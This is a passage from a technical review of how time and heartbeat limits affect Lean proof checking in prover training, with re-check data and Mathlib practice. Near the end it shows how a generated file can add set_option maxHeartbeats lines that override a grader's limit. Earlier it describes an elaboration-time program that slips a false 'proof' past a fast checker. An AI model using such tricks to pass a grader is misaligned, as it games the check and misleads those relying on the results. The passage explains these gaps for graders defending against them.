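Kim and Yun's rule works in the opposite direction. It gives a timed-out proof zero for both its outcome and its tactics, whereas the tactics of an ordinary wrong proof get −0.05 or −0.1. In a group of four attempts where none passes, a timeout therefore scores slightly better than an error. The effect is probably weak, because the tactic reward applies only to the first token of each tactic. Neither team trained a comparison model without its timeout rule, so the size of either effect is unknown.

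### Why the results differ

The two studies compared different sets of limits. Kim and Yun never tried 60 seconds, and Milikic and colleagues tried nothing between 13 and 60. Both results would fit a pattern in which raising the limit improves performance steeply while many valid proofs are still being cut off, then makes little difference or lowers it slightly. That pattern alone would not explain why 15 seconds was long enough for one prover and 13 seconds was too short for the other.

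Proof length is the most obvious possible explanation. A model that can write at most 1,024 tokens has less room for long chains of slow steps than one that can write 30,720, although the larger limit covers the whole response and not only the Lean code. Length can't be the full explanation, because Lu and colleagues found that a proof's length correlates only weakly with its compilation time.

Checking speed also differed, but that difference probably makes the disagreement harder to explain. Kim and Yun remark that simple proofs often exceeded five seconds, which suggests that their processors were slow or busy, or that the clock was already running while Lean loaded Mathlib. They do not describe the machines that ran Lean. Milikic and colleagues kept the libraries loaded between checks, so 13 seconds on their system may have allowed more actual checking than 15 seconds on Kim and Yun's.

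The amount of training also matters. One pass through the data took about 40,000 rollouts for Kim and Yun and about 174,000 for Milikic and colleagues. Kim and Yun also updated only a small set of added weights. If a limit slowly removes useful kinds of proof, it would have had less opportunity to do so in Kim and Yun's runs.

The loss at 13 seconds is better supported than the advantage of 10 or 15 seconds over 30, because the loss is large compared with the variation between the two hybrid runs. The advantage is worth testing again with several seeds.

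Kim and Yun's explanation also depends on short proofs being quick to check. Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) provide evidence on this in *ProofOptimizer*, for which they trained a 7-billion-parameter model to shorten Lean proofs. They applied it to 194 miniF2F proofs by the prover Goedel-Prover-V2, repeatedly sampling many shorter versions of each and keeping the shortest that Lean accepted. Of the final proofs, 114 ran more than 10% faster than the originals, but several ran much slower, usually because the model had replaced an efficient argument with a short brute-force one. For example, the tactic `interval_cases` fits on one line but makes Lean treat every value in a range as a separate case.

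They then ran the same model again, keeping the version with the fewest heartbeats in each round instead of the shortest. None of the proofs ended up slower than its original, and 138 ran more than 10% faster. The final proofs were only slightly longer than before. So shorter proofs are usually faster, as Kim and Yun's hypothesis requires, but a time limit and a preference for short text would reject different proofs in borderline cases, since a timeout removes a slow one-line search and keeps a long proof made of fast steps.

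### Grading time instead of cutting it off

Lu and colleagues note that training for formal proofs seldom uses a continuous measure such as compilation cost. The protocol prover in *Less Effort, Shorter Proofs* is an exception, although it works with Tamarin and builds its proofs one step at a time. A neural network proposes steps, Tamarin carries them out, and a tree search keeps track of the promising paths. Matthias Cosler and colleagues, who built it, give most steps the reward

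R = −(1 + β·b + α·t + τ·h)

The 1 is a fixed cost per step, which favours short proofs. The term b grows when a step leaves the prover with more options to consider, and h is a fixed penalty for a step that succeeds only under an extended timeout. The weights β, α and τ set how much each term counts. The term t measures the time Tamarin takes over the step, Δt, up to a ceiling:

t = min(Δt, t_clip) ÷ t_clip

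Because of the ceiling, t always lies between 0 and 1. If t_clip is 60 seconds and α is 0.1, the value in most of the published configurations, then ignoring other penalties, a 6-second step has a penalty of 1.01, a 59-second step about 1.10, and a step of 60 seconds or more exactly 1.10. Ten steps at the ceiling have the same total penalty as eleven instant ones, so the number of steps matters far more than their speed. Even when α is 0.3, the highest value in the published configurations, ten steps at the ceiling have the same total penalty as thirteen instant ones.

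When a step exceeds the ordinary timeout, the system tries it again with more time. If the step succeeds, the search can use it at the higher penalty; if it fails again, the search drops it. Unlike with a plain cutoff, finishing earlier always improves the reward for steps below t_clip, and running slightly past the ordinary timeout incurs a fixed penalty instead of forfeiting the entire reward. An agent trained this way therefore has a reason to stay further from the limit and loses less if noise pushes a step over it. However, steps that take longer than t_clip but finish within the ordinary timeout all receive the same penalty, so if t_clip is well below the timeout, the agent again has no reason to save time between the two.

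Cosler and colleagues tested the system on 16 protocol models. On a model of WPA2, the Wi-Fi security standard, it proved 73 of 85 properties, against 43 for the better of Tamarin's two general-purpose search heuristics. On one of the 5G authentication protocols it proved all 13, against 9. It did worse on SPDM, a protocol for authenticating hardware components, proving 37 of 49 against 43. A single call to Tamarin there could reach its 10-minute timeout, and the retries could add up to 90 minutes each time the search expanded a position. Longer timeouts allow slow steps to finish instead of being rejected, but they leave less time to explore alternatives.

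Where the system and the general-purpose heuristics both found proofs, the system's were shorter or equally long on average for every model. These results don't isolate the effect of the time penalties, because the reward also penalises every step and the tree search differs from Tamarin's usual method in many other ways. Cosler and colleagues report no run without the time penalties. They give the sizes of the finished proofs but not how long Tamarin takes to check them.

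This system's tree search also uses the rewards themselves, so a time penalty of 0.1 remains a tenth of the penalty for a step, whereas GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which can magnify the time penalty. A Lean team that wanted a mild time penalty could leave out the division, as Gu and colleagues did when they used reinforcement learning to train their proof shortener. If seven proofs earned a reward of 1 and a slow one earned 0.99, the slow proof would then score −0.00875 and the others +0.00125.

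Their run is the nearest Lean example of a graded penalty, because the reward was the fraction by which a valid rewrite shortened the proof. A single attempt shortened miniF2F proofs by 45.1% on average before this training and by 63.6% afterwards. A prover can evidently learn to reduce a quantity that the reward measures continuously. However, length is easier to learn to reduce than checking time or heartbeats, and none of these Lean experiments tried to reduce either of those through similar training.

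### How close the accepted proofs came

None of these studies reports how far below the time limit the passing proofs finished. Kim and Yun give benchmark scores and response lengths for each timeout. Gu and colleagues compare checking times before and after shortening the proofs, but don't compare them with any limit. Milikic and colleagues recorded when each Lean verdict arrived and used these times to replay their 90-second cutoff. They counted from the first request in the batch, so a proof that waited 80 seconds for a free worker and then took two seconds to check would be recorded at 82 seconds. As of December 2026, no other training study seems to have published the distribution of these margins either.

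If the prover could easily have replaced its slow proofs with fast ones, the shorter 13-second limit should have lowered its pass@1 only slightly. Pass@1 fell by 2.6 points, which indirectly suggests that one pass of training gave the prover only limited control over checking time. With so little control, it would also be hard for a prover to time its proofs to finish in the last second before a timeout.

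Milikic and colleagues came close to running the direct test. Their 13-second and 60-second copies started from the same model and trained on the same problems with the same settings. For the pass@32 results, each copy wrote 46,848 candidate proofs of the same theorems, and Lean checked them under a 180-second limit, which is longer than either training limit. If the checking times were kept, they could be used to test whether, on the theorems both copies solved, the 13-second copy wrote fewer proofs that took over 13 seconds to check, or more that took just under 13 seconds, than the 60-second copy did.

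## Re-checks with more time, other checkers and busier machines

A timeout ends a check without settling whether the proof is valid. To find out, someone has to run the proof again with more time, on a less busy machine or in a different checker.

### Ten times longer for 870 proofs

Milikic and colleagues re-ran every timeout in a sample of 24,576 training rollouts, raising the limit from 60 seconds to 600. Under the 60-second limit, Lean had finished checking 23,489 of the rollouts and accepted 63.9% of those. Another 217 contained no Lean code that the system could extract, and the remaining 870 had timed out.

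| Result at 600 s | Proofs | Share of the 870 |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 463 | 53.2% |
| Invalid | 334 | 38.4% |
| Still no verdict | 73 | 8.4% |

Lean had accepted about 15,010 proofs within 60 seconds. With the 463 from the second run, the sample has about 15,473 known valid proofs, 3.0% of which had received no reward because of the limit. If all 73 unresolved proofs were also valid, the share would be 3.4%.

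Of the 797 timed-out proofs that the longer run resolved, 58.1% were valid, not far below the 63.9% for proofs that Lean judged in time. A timeout is therefore only weak evidence that this prover's proof is wrong. Some of the 334 proofs counted as invalid may also contain no mistake. Milikic and colleagues describe a limit of 800,000 heartbeats for their benchmark, and if they kept it in the longer run, a proof that exceeded it would count as invalid.

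A 3% loss can affect training a lot or very little, depending on how the lost proofs are spread across groups. The sample is the size of 24 training steps, or 3,072 groups of eight rollouts. If it consists of complete groups, the 463 unrewarded proofs could be in as few as 58 groups or as many as 463 (15%). Slow proofs probably cluster, because some theorems need heavy computation however the prover approaches them. On those theorems, the limit may remove every valid proof, leaving no positive signal. On other theorems, it removes one pass among several.

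The two models that predict Lean's verdicts in the hybrid training method accepted 371 of the 463 slow valid proofs (80.1%), compared with 85.1% of the valid proofs that Lean had judged within 60 seconds. The models were therefore only slightly worse at recognising slow proofs, and their predictions can restore most of the rewards lost to timeouts.

Milikic and colleagues do not report how long each proof took in the second run, so the number that narrowly missed the 60-second limit is unknown. A proof that needed 61 seconds and one that needed 599 both count as valid. They also do not describe how busy the machine was. Some of the 463 may have timed out only because other checks were competing for the processors, and might have passed a second 60-second run.

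*Lean-PEP* (Guo and Ang, 2026) reports checking times for seven slow, valid, machine-generated proofs. A program produced them without a language model, by filling in a fixed template to turn numerical results about optimisation algorithms into Lean proofs. The seven proofs have the same structure but different numbers, and each took between 46.46 and 68.46 seconds to check on one Apple laptop. All passed, because the limit was 900 seconds. A 60-second limit would have accepted the fastest and rejected the slowest. All seven would have passed a 60-second limit on a machine that took 13% less time, and all would have failed it on one that took 30% more.

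### Accepted proofs run a second time

Re-running proofs that Lean has already accepted can reveal passes that do not repeat. While testing how well a model predicts Lean's messages, Milikic and colleagues re-ran 2,004 programs from their benchmark, half labelled valid and half invalid. The new results differed from the stored labels for four programs, or 0.2%.

They do not explain why the four labels changed, or say whether they went from valid to invalid or the reverse. The second run also differed from the first in ways unrelated to time. It recorded the proof state at every tactic, after the software had moved some tactics onto their own lines.

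More importantly for near-limit proofs, the comparison left out runs that returned no verdict. A proof that passed the first time and hit a wall-clock timeout the second time would have been excluded instead of counted as a contradiction. The random sample of 1,002 accepted proofs probably included very few that had come close to the benchmark's 180-second limit anyway, because only 418 of the 81,660 proofs collected for the benchmark timed out.

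In a larger re-check, the same group ran 23,092 proofs by another prover, Pythagoras-Prover-4B, under Lean 4.9 and 4.15. The verdicts agreed for 98.9% of them. Of the 259 that changed, 247 went from valid to invalid under the newer version. Only about a third of this prover's benchmark proofs are valid, so the 247 are roughly 3% of the proofs accepted by the older version. The researchers do not separate proofs that ran out of heartbeats from proofs that failed because of a renamed lemma or a changed tactic, so the heartbeat limit accounts for the loss of at most roughly 3%.

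### The same proofs on a busier machine

*AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026) measures how checking times change when the proofs, the machine and the Lean version stay the same. AXLE is an online service for checking and editing Lean proofs, run by the company Axiom Math. The researchers randomly chose 5,000 proofs from a public collection of competition problems solved by DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5. They checked them on a server with eight processor cores, with a limit of 150 seconds per proof.

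One test compared three ways of running Lean, with eight proofs in progress at once. AXLE and the Kimina Lean Server, a widely used checking program, both keep Mathlib loaded between proofs. The third method started a new Lean process for every proof. Another test ran AXLE alone with 1 to 16 proofs in progress.

| Method | Proofs at once | Median time | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AXLE | 1 | 0.96 s | 5.73 s |
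| AXLE | 8 | 1.05 s | 5.99 s |
| AXLE | 16 | 4.68 s | 11.4 s |
| Kimina Lean Server | 8 | 0.75 s | 6.38 s |
| New Lean process each time | 8 | 5.14 s | 9.81 s |

In every row, 4,708 proofs passed, 287 failed and 5 timed out. Each proof also got the same verdict under all three methods.

Running eight proofs at once instead of one barely changed the times, because each proof still had its own core. At 16, the proofs had to share cores. The server finished 2.09 proofs per second at both 8 and 16, so the average time per proof must have doubled, from about 3.8 seconds to 7.7. The median rose by a factor of 4.5 (3.6 seconds) and the 90th percentile by a factor of 1.9 (5.4 seconds). Because the increases were closer in seconds than in proportion, overload on this server acted more like a delay of a few seconds added to every proof than like the percentage noise assumed in the theoretical argument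 above. Such a delay affects quick proofs under short limits the most.

The verdict totals stayed the same because 150 seconds is far more than these proofs need. At normal load, nine in ten finished within 6 seconds, at most one twenty-fifth of the limit. If overload doubles a proof's time, it can cause a timeout only if the proof already took more than 75 seconds. The unchanged totals suggest that almost none of the 5,000 proofs fell in that range, but they are not evidence that verdicts are safe from overload in general.

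With a 10-second limit, the extra load would have caused more timeouts. With 8 proofs checked at once, fewer than 500 of the 5,000 checks would have timed out, since 90% finished within 5.99 seconds. With 16 at once, more than 500 would have, since a tenth of the checks took 11.4 seconds or longer. Some of those would have been wrong proofs, but only 292 of the 5,000 failed or timed out at 150 seconds, so at least 208 of the slowest 500 must have been valid. Xin and colleagues do not publish the full distribution of times, so the number of valid proofs lost purely to the extra load can't be calculated. With a 4-second limit, more than half of the checks would have finished in time with 8 proofs at once, and fewer than half with 16.

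These proofs were also easier than those a prover writes during training. Most had compiled before, and only 0.1% timed out at 150 seconds, whereas 3.5% of the training rollouts that Milikic and colleagues sampled timed out at 60 seconds. A training run has many more proofs close to its time limit, so the same overload would probably change more verdicts there. Milikic and colleagues ran their benchmark with 64 checks at once on 64 cores, or one check per core, a load at which AXLE's times had barely increased.

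### Loading Mathlib inside the limit

The last row of the table shows how long Lean takes to reach the proof. Starting a new process each time added 4.1 seconds to AXLE's median and 3.8 seconds to its 90th percentile, so loading Mathlib took about as long for quick proofs as for slow ones.

If a grader with a 5-second limit started the clock when it launched Lean, more than half of the 5,000 checks would time out, including those of at least 2,200 valid proofs. With Mathlib already loaded, the median check would finish with a margin of nearly 5, though more than a tenth of the checks would still exceed 5 seconds because the proofs themselves are slow. For a large share of the proofs, the verdict would depend only on whether the grader loads Mathlib before or after starting the clock.

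Under a 60-second limit, four seconds of loading affects only proofs that need between 56 and 60 seconds of checking. A cold start may take longer than four seconds, however. Xin and colleagues had each system import Mathlib once before timing it, so the operating system probably still held the library's files in memory. The first check after a machine restarts would have to read them from disk.

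Even two systems that keep Mathlib loaded can rank differently under different time limits. With a limit of 1 second, Kimina would finish more than half of the checks and AXLE fewer than half. With a limit of 6 seconds, AXLE would finish just over 90% and Kimina just under. Xin and colleagues attribute AXLE's slower median time to the separate protected process it runs for each request, which stops one proof from affecting the next.

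Loading time also makes the check that decides the outcome slower than the checks an agent runs while it works. *LeanFlow* (Milikić, Guilloud and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that stores Lean's state just before the theorem it is working on and tests each new draft from there. On short files with five declarations, this was 9 to 14 times faster than checking the file again from the top. Final acceptance still requires an ordinary build of the file or project. An agent that judged its margin from the quick checks would overestimate it, because those checks leave out the loading and all the earlier declarations.

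### What a stricter checker adds

A file can compile without proving its theorem. It can include a program that runs during elaboration and adds a declaration to Lean's environment (its store of accepted definitions and theorems) without passing it through the kernel. Xin and colleagues give an example that adds a "proof" of a false statement this way. AXLE's checker, verify_proof, accepts this proof because, for speed, it assumes that every declaration has been through the kernel.

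Stricter checkers close this gap by replaying the proof, which means passing the finished proof terms through the kernel again from a clean environment. Replay doesn't rerun the tactics, so a proof that was slow because of a long `grind` search may replay quickly. But replay does have to repeat any long calculation that a proof gives the kernel. The proofs that Guo and Ang generated contain such calculations because they use the tactic `decide +kernel`, which has the kernel evaluate a yes-or-no question directly. If that calculation accounts for most of the proofs' 46 to 68 seconds, replay could nearly double the time.

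The work replay adds also depends on how much of the environment it covers. Comparator, a checker from the organisation that develops Lean, does the most. According to its page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, it builds the problem statement and the submitted solution separately, each in a sandbox, and exports both results. It then compares the statements, checks which axioms the proof uses and replays the solution's environment through the kernel. Another checker, SafeVerify, also replays the proof but, according to its Reservoir page, covers only the submitted file, not the libraries it imports.

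Xin and colleagues timed all three checkers on 1,000 real requests to their service, four at a time on a 16-core server, with a limit of 600 seconds.

| Checker | Median time | No verdict after 600 s |
|---|---|---|
| AXLE's verify_proof | 0.97 s | 0 |
| SafeVerify | 10.1 s | 1 |
| Comparator | 95.7 s | 62 |

When two checkers both reached a verdict, they nearly always agreed. AXLE and Comparator gave the same answer on all 938 requests that Comparator decided. AXLE and SafeVerify differed on 7 of 999. All 7 differences came from how Lean names private helper declarations and were unrelated to time.

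In this sample, almost all of the 62 requests that Comparator left undecided at its 600-second limit were bad submissions. Published totals show that AXLE accepted 58 of the 938 requests that Comparator decided, and the comparison with SafeVerify shows that AXLE accepted either 58 or 59 of all 1,000. AXLE therefore accepted at most one of the 62 undecided requests and rejected the rest.

Comparator checks the statements and axioms before it replays anything. If it stops at the first failure, the high rejection rate means that most of these requests never reached the replay, and building and exporting the files must account for much of the median time of 95.7 seconds. Xin and colleagues attribute the overall gap in speed to a combination of causes, including reloading the imports, replay and sandboxing, but they don't time each one.

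A limit that suits an ordinary check can be too short for a strict one. The documentation for Axiom Math's *comparator*, an online version of the same tool, gives an example request with a timeout of 120 seconds. That is about 1.25 times the median of 95.7 seconds, so the median request would exceed the limit on a machine 30% slower. The comparison is rough because the online version runs an older release of Lean and may use different hardware.

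Demand for this kind of checking has grown. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says that AI models became good at finding bugs in Lean's kernel during 2026, and repeats the advice to export important proofs and run them through several independent checkers. A grader that runs several checkers needs either a longer time limit or a separate one for each checker.

### Proofs that only just passed

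In all this work, only proofs that had failed to finish received extra time. Giving them more time shows how many valid proofs a limit rejects, but not how often a proof accepted after 58 seconds would fail on its next run. Measuring that requires taking proofs that passed just inside a limit and re-running them under the same limit. The closest work is by Milikic and colleagues, who re-ran accepted proofs but chose them at random rather than by how near they had come to a timeout.

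Research on software testing offers a model for such a study. In *Taming Timeout Flakiness*, Berndt, Baltes and Bach (2024) ran several hundred tests of SAP HANA, a large commercial database system, at least 100 times each on unchanged code. In one set of 100 runs, 49% of the tests passed on some runs and failed on others. Across all the runs, timeouts caused about 70% of these inconsistent failures. When the researchers multiplied every time limit by ten and ran the tests 100 more times on a later version of the code, 17% of the tests were inconsistent.

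In one of their examples, a test's average running time rose gradually over successive versions of the code. The test began to fail intermittently when its average approached the time limit, and stopped failing when the developers raised the limit. The theoretical argument predicts this pattern for near-limit proofs.

Another test in their data passed 85% of the time under a limit of 3 minutes. Doubling the limit to 6 minutes raised that only to 96%, and the slowest of more than 500 runs needed a limit of 31 minutes. In the noise model used earlier, those two pass rates would require a standard deviation of about 0.97 rather than 0.05. A database test depends on networks, disks and other programs far more than a Lean proof does, so Lean's times are probably much steadier. But a faulty or overloaded machine can occasionally make a run slow enough to exceed a margin that easily covers ordinary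 variation.

Program verification provides a second comparison. Verification languages such as Dafny turn claims about a program into logical formulas and pass them to an SMT solver, which searches for a proof and stops at a time limit. Small changes to a formula can make the search much longer, even when they don't change its meaning. *Mariposa* (2023), a benchmark that grew out of a large study of this effect, describes over three million formulas generated from six verification projects, which took about 578 days of processor time to run.

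Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026), in *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, shuffled the order of the statements in each formula and ran 60,000 of the resulting versions through two solvers, with a 20-minute limit. Where every version of a formula finished, the slower formulas tended to vary more in running time, even relative to their average. They also point out that the limit affects how stable a set of formulas appears. One solver finished about 95% of a random sample in time, but the times for a given formula typically varied by 22% around their mean, which could have changed many outcomes under a shorter limit.

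If slow Lean proofs also vary more than quick ones, noise measured on typical proofs would understate the risk for those near a limit. But the parallel is imperfect because shuffling a formula changes the solver's input, which is more like making a small edit to a proof than running the same text again. Cheng's measurements on two machines showed that heartbeat counts for an unchanged proof barely change between runs.

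Some of this fragility comes from the solver, not the formulas. *A Deeper Look at Depth* (2026) describes changes to the solver Z3, tested on 60 formulas from the *Mariposa* benchmark, with 99 altered versions of each and a limit of 60 seconds. With the changes, up to 85% fewer formulas had outcomes that varied between their altered versions. Improvements to Lean's search tactics could plausibly make generated proofs less fragile too, without changing the provers or the limits.

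A study of near-limit Lean proofs would need little computing time compared with training a prover. A researcher could take 100 proofs that a grader accepted after 50 to 60 seconds under a 60-second limit and run each one 100 times, which would take about 150 hours of processor time, or under three hours on 64 workers. The re-runs should have a much longer limit, so that each one yields a time as well as a verdict, and the researcher could repeat them at two levels of load. Recording heartbeats would show whether a slow run had done more work or had only waited longer. The researcher has to select proofs by the time of the original accepted run, because selecting by average time over the new runs would miss proofs that usually take 65 seconds and passed once by luck.

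## Lean users' reports of proofs that later exceed the limit

Some Mathlib contributors used to create near-limit proofs deliberately. When a slow proof exceeded the default limit of 200,000 heartbeats, they raised maxHeartbeats for that proof to the smallest value that worked. In June 2023, Morrison asked them to stop, because a small change earlier in the library could push such a proof back over its limit and cause an error in a distant file for whoever made the change. Morrison gave 1643256 as an example of a setting with no useful content. Jujian Zhang, whose code had prompted the request, had used Mathlib's counting tool to find the smallest possible number.

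### How much margin to leave

Morrison recommended setting the limit to the smallest sufficient number of the form 200,000 × 2^k (400,000, 800,000, 1,600,000 and so on). Jireh Loreaux thought a margin of up to a factor of two was far too much, and wanted a limit 10 to 20% above what the proof uses so that contributors would find out when their changes slowed something down. Morrison was willing to accept a factor of 1.2, and Mario Carneiro suggested rounding the result to two significant figures.

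The table applies each rule to a proof that uses 410,000 heartbeats and to a slightly cheaper one.

| Rule | Limit for 410,000 | Margin | Limit for 390,000 | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest value that works | 410,000 | 1.00 | 390,000 | 1.00 |
| Loreaux, 10% | 451,000 | 1.10 | 429,000 | 1.10 |
| Loreaux, 20% | 492,000 | 1.20 | 468,000 | 1.20 |
| Carneiro, 20% and rounded | 490,000 | 1.20 | 470,000 | 1.21 |
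| Morrison, 200,000 × 2^k | 800,000 | 1.95 | 400,000 | 1.03 |

Morrison's rule gives the first proof the largest margin and the second nearly the smallest, because the margin depends on how far the proof falls below the next step. The rule can leave a proof with almost as small a margin as the practice it was meant to replace. None of the rules helps a proof that uses 195,000 heartbeats, because it passes under the default limit with a margin of 1.03 and nobody has to choose a limit for it.

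Marcus Rossel asked why people shouldn't set the limit to ten billion. Carneiro answered that reviewers would then miss the chance to look again if the proof later became much slower. Carneiro considers both adding a raised limit and increasing an existing one a "code smell", a sign that code may need rework. Mathlib therefore uses the limit partly as an alarm. A tight limit catches slowdowns early but is also triggered by changes that don't matter. If nobody maintains a collection of generated proofs, nobody responds to the alarm, and a tight limit only makes more proofs fail.

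Contributors also disagreed about whether raising the limit was acceptable. In a May 2023 discussion, *maxHeartbeats*, Tan (2023) argued that it was fine if it worked, while Patrick Massot called it a last resort. Eric Wieser said a high limit could be better than an ugly workaround, because a later version of Lean might make the high limit unnecessary, leaving no workaround to undo. When Li (2023), in *relate to (deterministic) timeout*, asked how to get a long proof through, Morrison explained how to raise the limit but begged users not to, and recommended proofs of at most ten lines.

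In the discussion that Buzzard opened in July 2023, Wieser later proposed a new command that would state the expected number of heartbeats and give an error if the actual number differed by more than 20%. For the 410,000-heartbeat proof, Lean would give an error above 492,000 or below 328,000, so contributors would learn of improvements as well as slowdowns. Mathlib kept set_option instead of adopting the command.

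### Why an unchanged proof comes to use more

*CI failing in untouched file* (Khovanov, 2026) describes the best-measured case, from January 2026. Khovanov had proposed a new Mathlib file that no other file imported, and an automatic check failed on lemmas in a file that the proposal did not change. The check loads all of Mathlib and runs `simp` on both sides of every lemma that `simp` uses as a rewriting rule. For one lemma, `simp` began a type-class search for a property that Lean could not establish, so the search tried every route before failing. The new file added a fact about real closed fields, which gave the search another route to try.

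Before the change, the search used 19,452 heartbeats, just under the separate limit of 20,000 for type-class searches, and `simp` continued after the search failed. With the new file, the search needed 22,693 heartbeats, 17% more, so it reached the limit and `simp` stopped with an error. Yaël Dillies had hit the same timeout while working on a different change. The failure was in a style check, so no existing theorem stopped compiling, but a proof that triggered the same search would reach the same limit.

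Khovanov then changed two rules so that attempts that could not succeed would fail sooner, which reduced the search to 15,502 heartbeats. The fix soon seemed not to work on the latest version of Mathlib. If a whole proof grew by 17%, a 10% margin would be too small and a 20% margin just enough. But a single search is usually only part of a proof's work, so a 17% increase in one search would normally raise the proof's total by less than 17%.

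New rewriting rules can have a much larger effect than this. van Doorn (2024), in *performance when importing Mathlib*, timed one call to `simp` that evaluates a polynomial at 2. The call took 53.5 milliseconds with only the necessary part of Mathlib imported, but 6.81 seconds, about 127 times as long, with all of it imported. Other users traced the slowdown to one rule about multiplying the polynomial X by a number. The rule does not apply in this proof, but Lean takes about five seconds to determine this. When Buzzard stopped `simp` from using the rule, the call was fast again.

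Van Doorn compared two sets of imports rather than two dates, and measured time in seconds instead of heartbeats. Still, if Mathlib had gained that rule after someone wrote the proof, a file that imports the whole library would have slowed down in the same way. A proof can avoid this slowdown by listing the rules that `simp` may use. Van Doorn's call took 34.5 milliseconds with such a list, even with all of Mathlib imported. The list does not protect against the kind of change Khovanov made, because type-class searches can still try every new instance.

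An update to Lean can also push a proof over the limit. Pong (2026), in *maxHeartsbeats increase after updating to v4.27.0*, posted a proof from a physics library that passes on Lean 4.24 and exceeds the default limit from 4.27 onwards. Buzzard's trace pointed to a comparison between two expressions, which Lean takes a long time to reject. Each version of Lean needs a matching version of Mathlib, so the report doesn't show whether Lean or Mathlib caused the increase.

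Updates also often reduce the number of heartbeats a proof uses. In *Running out of heartbeats*, Tao (2023) reported a lemma that used 331,174 heartbeats. Mauricio Collares ran it on a newer Lean and Mathlib and got 75,262, less than a quarter as many, probably because Lean had become better at reusing the results of earlier comparisons. In the same month that Tan defended raised limits, Morrison found that 29 of 31 raised limits were unnecessary on an experimental branch of Mathlib that used a modified Lean. The next update may therefore move a near-limit proof further below the limit instead of making it fail.

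These cases show that an unchanged proof can pass and later exceed the limit. They can't show how often this happens to generated proofs, because the code was written by people, and users post when something breaks, not when an old proof passes again. Some reports do not identify a cause. For example, Lavino (2024), in *(deterministic) timeout*, described code that had run well and then began to time out with no edits, but posted no code for others to test.

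Generated proofs also lack the maintenance that Mathlib's proofs receive. Mathlib's automatic build tests each proposed change against the rest of the library, so someone has to repair any proof that the change pushes over its limit. A year of Lean and Mathlib updates may pass before anyone reruns a generated proof stored in a dataset.

### What #count_heartbeats measures

The tool that Zhang used is now called `#count_heartbeats`. A user writes `#count_heartbeats in` above a declaration. The tool reads Lean's heartbeat counter, runs the declaration with the limit turned off, then reads the counter again and takes the difference. Morrison posted its code in the thread that Commelin began in 2024.

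If the heartbeat count is below the current limit, the tool reports both numbers without suggesting a change, even when they are almost equal. Otherwise it doubles the current limit until the count fits, and suggests a set_option line with that value. For a proof that uses 410,000 heartbeats under the default limit, it suggests 800,000. Mathlib's documentation still includes the power-of-two rule and advice against setting the limit as low as possible, so the factor of 1.2 Morrison was ready to accept in 2023 never replaced it.

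The tool turns the limit off, so a proof that never finishes will keep running. Commelin found about half of a computer's processor cores fully busy for minutes after using it. Morrison explained that editing a declaration under the tool can start hundreds of copies that Lean cannot cancel. Anyone who measures generated proofs this way also needs a wall-clock timeout.

The tool can also count heartbeats for every declaration that follows it in a file, except those inside certain grouped definitions. A researcher could use this to find near-limit proofs in a large collection without marking each one.

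### Counts that come out too low

The number the tool reports sometimes differs from the one Lean compares with the limit. In the 2023 discussion, Yury Kudryashov had a declaration that timed out although the tool gave a figure below the limit. Kudryashov suspected the `simps!` attribute, which makes Lean generate extra lemmas from a definition. Morrison had expected the tool to count that work. Kyle Miller agreed after looking at the code, but noted that the count might be unreliable if some of it ran on another thread, since each thread has its own counter. The discussion ended without anyone finding the cause.

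Lean later began elaborating theorems in separate threads, which caused a much larger error. Kudryashov (2025), in *Is count_heartbeats broken*, suspected that this change had stopped the tool from working properly. Buzzard tried three tiny proofs and couldn't reproduce the problem, but five months later Michael Stoll posted a clear case. The tool reported 336 heartbeats for a lemma in number theory, although one tactic in it took 3.5 seconds. With parallel elaboration turned off, the tool reported 126,266. The default limit is about 595 times the first figure and 1.58 times the second.

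The lemma required the same work in both of Stoll's measurements, but the tool had failed to count most of it. The same day, Morrison wrote a fix that turns off parallel elaboration while the tool counts. Heartbeat counts people collected with the tool in 2025 may be far too low if they left parallel elaboration on.

No public report seems to document a substantial difference in heartbeats between operating systems or processors when the code, Lean version and Mathlib version are the same. Cheng's counts on two machines were nearly identical. Counts do differ slightly between versions of Lean, and after Reichert reported the broken test, Damiano Testa changed Mathlib's tests to round counts down to the nearest 1,000. Wieser had seen some value in exact counts as an early warning, provided developers felt free to update the number whenever a test failed.

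### Mathlib's current rules

Contributors who raise a limit in Mathlib now have to restrict the change to one declaration and explain it in a comment. Linters, programs that check code for bad practice, enforce both rules. The linter that checks for the comment, described in Mathlib's *Linter against deprecated syntax*, also covers the limit on type-class searches. Neither rule sets a maximum for the limit or specifies how much margin it should leave.

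These rules have little force outside Mathlib. According to Mathlib's *Style linters*, the linter for the one-declaration form is on by default in Mathlib and off elsewhere. In the discussion Buzzard opened, Siddhartha Gadgil described setting very large limits for whole files when running Lean programs unattended, and argued against restricting the practice for everyone.

Mathlib also treats raised limits as technical debt, meaning shortcuts that someone should eventually clean up. At Morrison's request, the weekly debt totals posted to the community's chat server began to include them (github mathlib4 bot, 2024, *Technical Debt Counters*). There were 30 raised limits in late June 2024 and 9 on 11 August 2025. That day, Morrison announced that all but 3 were no longer necessary. The count was 2 a week later and 3 in mid-December 2025.

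Removing a raised heartbeat limit that a proof no longer needs can leave the proof close to the default limit of 200,000. Suppose a proof once used 210,000 heartbeats, so a contributor raised its limit to 400,000, and later improvements brought its use down to 195,000. Removing the raised limit would then cut the ratio of the limit to the heartbeats used from 2.05 to 1.03. Morrison reported which raised limits Mathlib could do without, but not how many heartbeats the affected proofs still used.

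## Generated proofs that raise their own limit

A model that writes a whole Lean file can also write the line that sets the heartbeat limit. Suppose a grader puts a limit of 400,000 at the top of every file, and a model returns everything below it:

```
import Mathlib
set_option maxHeartbeats 400000        -- the grader's header

theorem step_one ... := by ...         -- limit 400,000

set_option maxHeartbeats 1000000 in    -- written by the model
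theorem step_two ... := by ...         -- limit 1,000,000

theorem step_three ... := by ...       -- limit 400,000

set_option maxHeartbeats 0             -- written by the model
theorem step_four ... := by ...        -- no limit
theorem main_result ... := by ...      -- no limit
```

Lean applies the most recent setting still in force, so a set_option line in the generated proof overrides one the grader placed before it. It also overrides a value given on the command line, which only sets the file's starting value. To enforce its own limit, a grader has to inspect or rewrite what the model submits.

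Setting maxHeartbeats to 0 removes that limit, but each type-class search still has a separate limit of 20,000 heartbeats. A proof that fails because one search is too long will still fail, however high the model sets maxHeartbeats.

### What stops the proof instead

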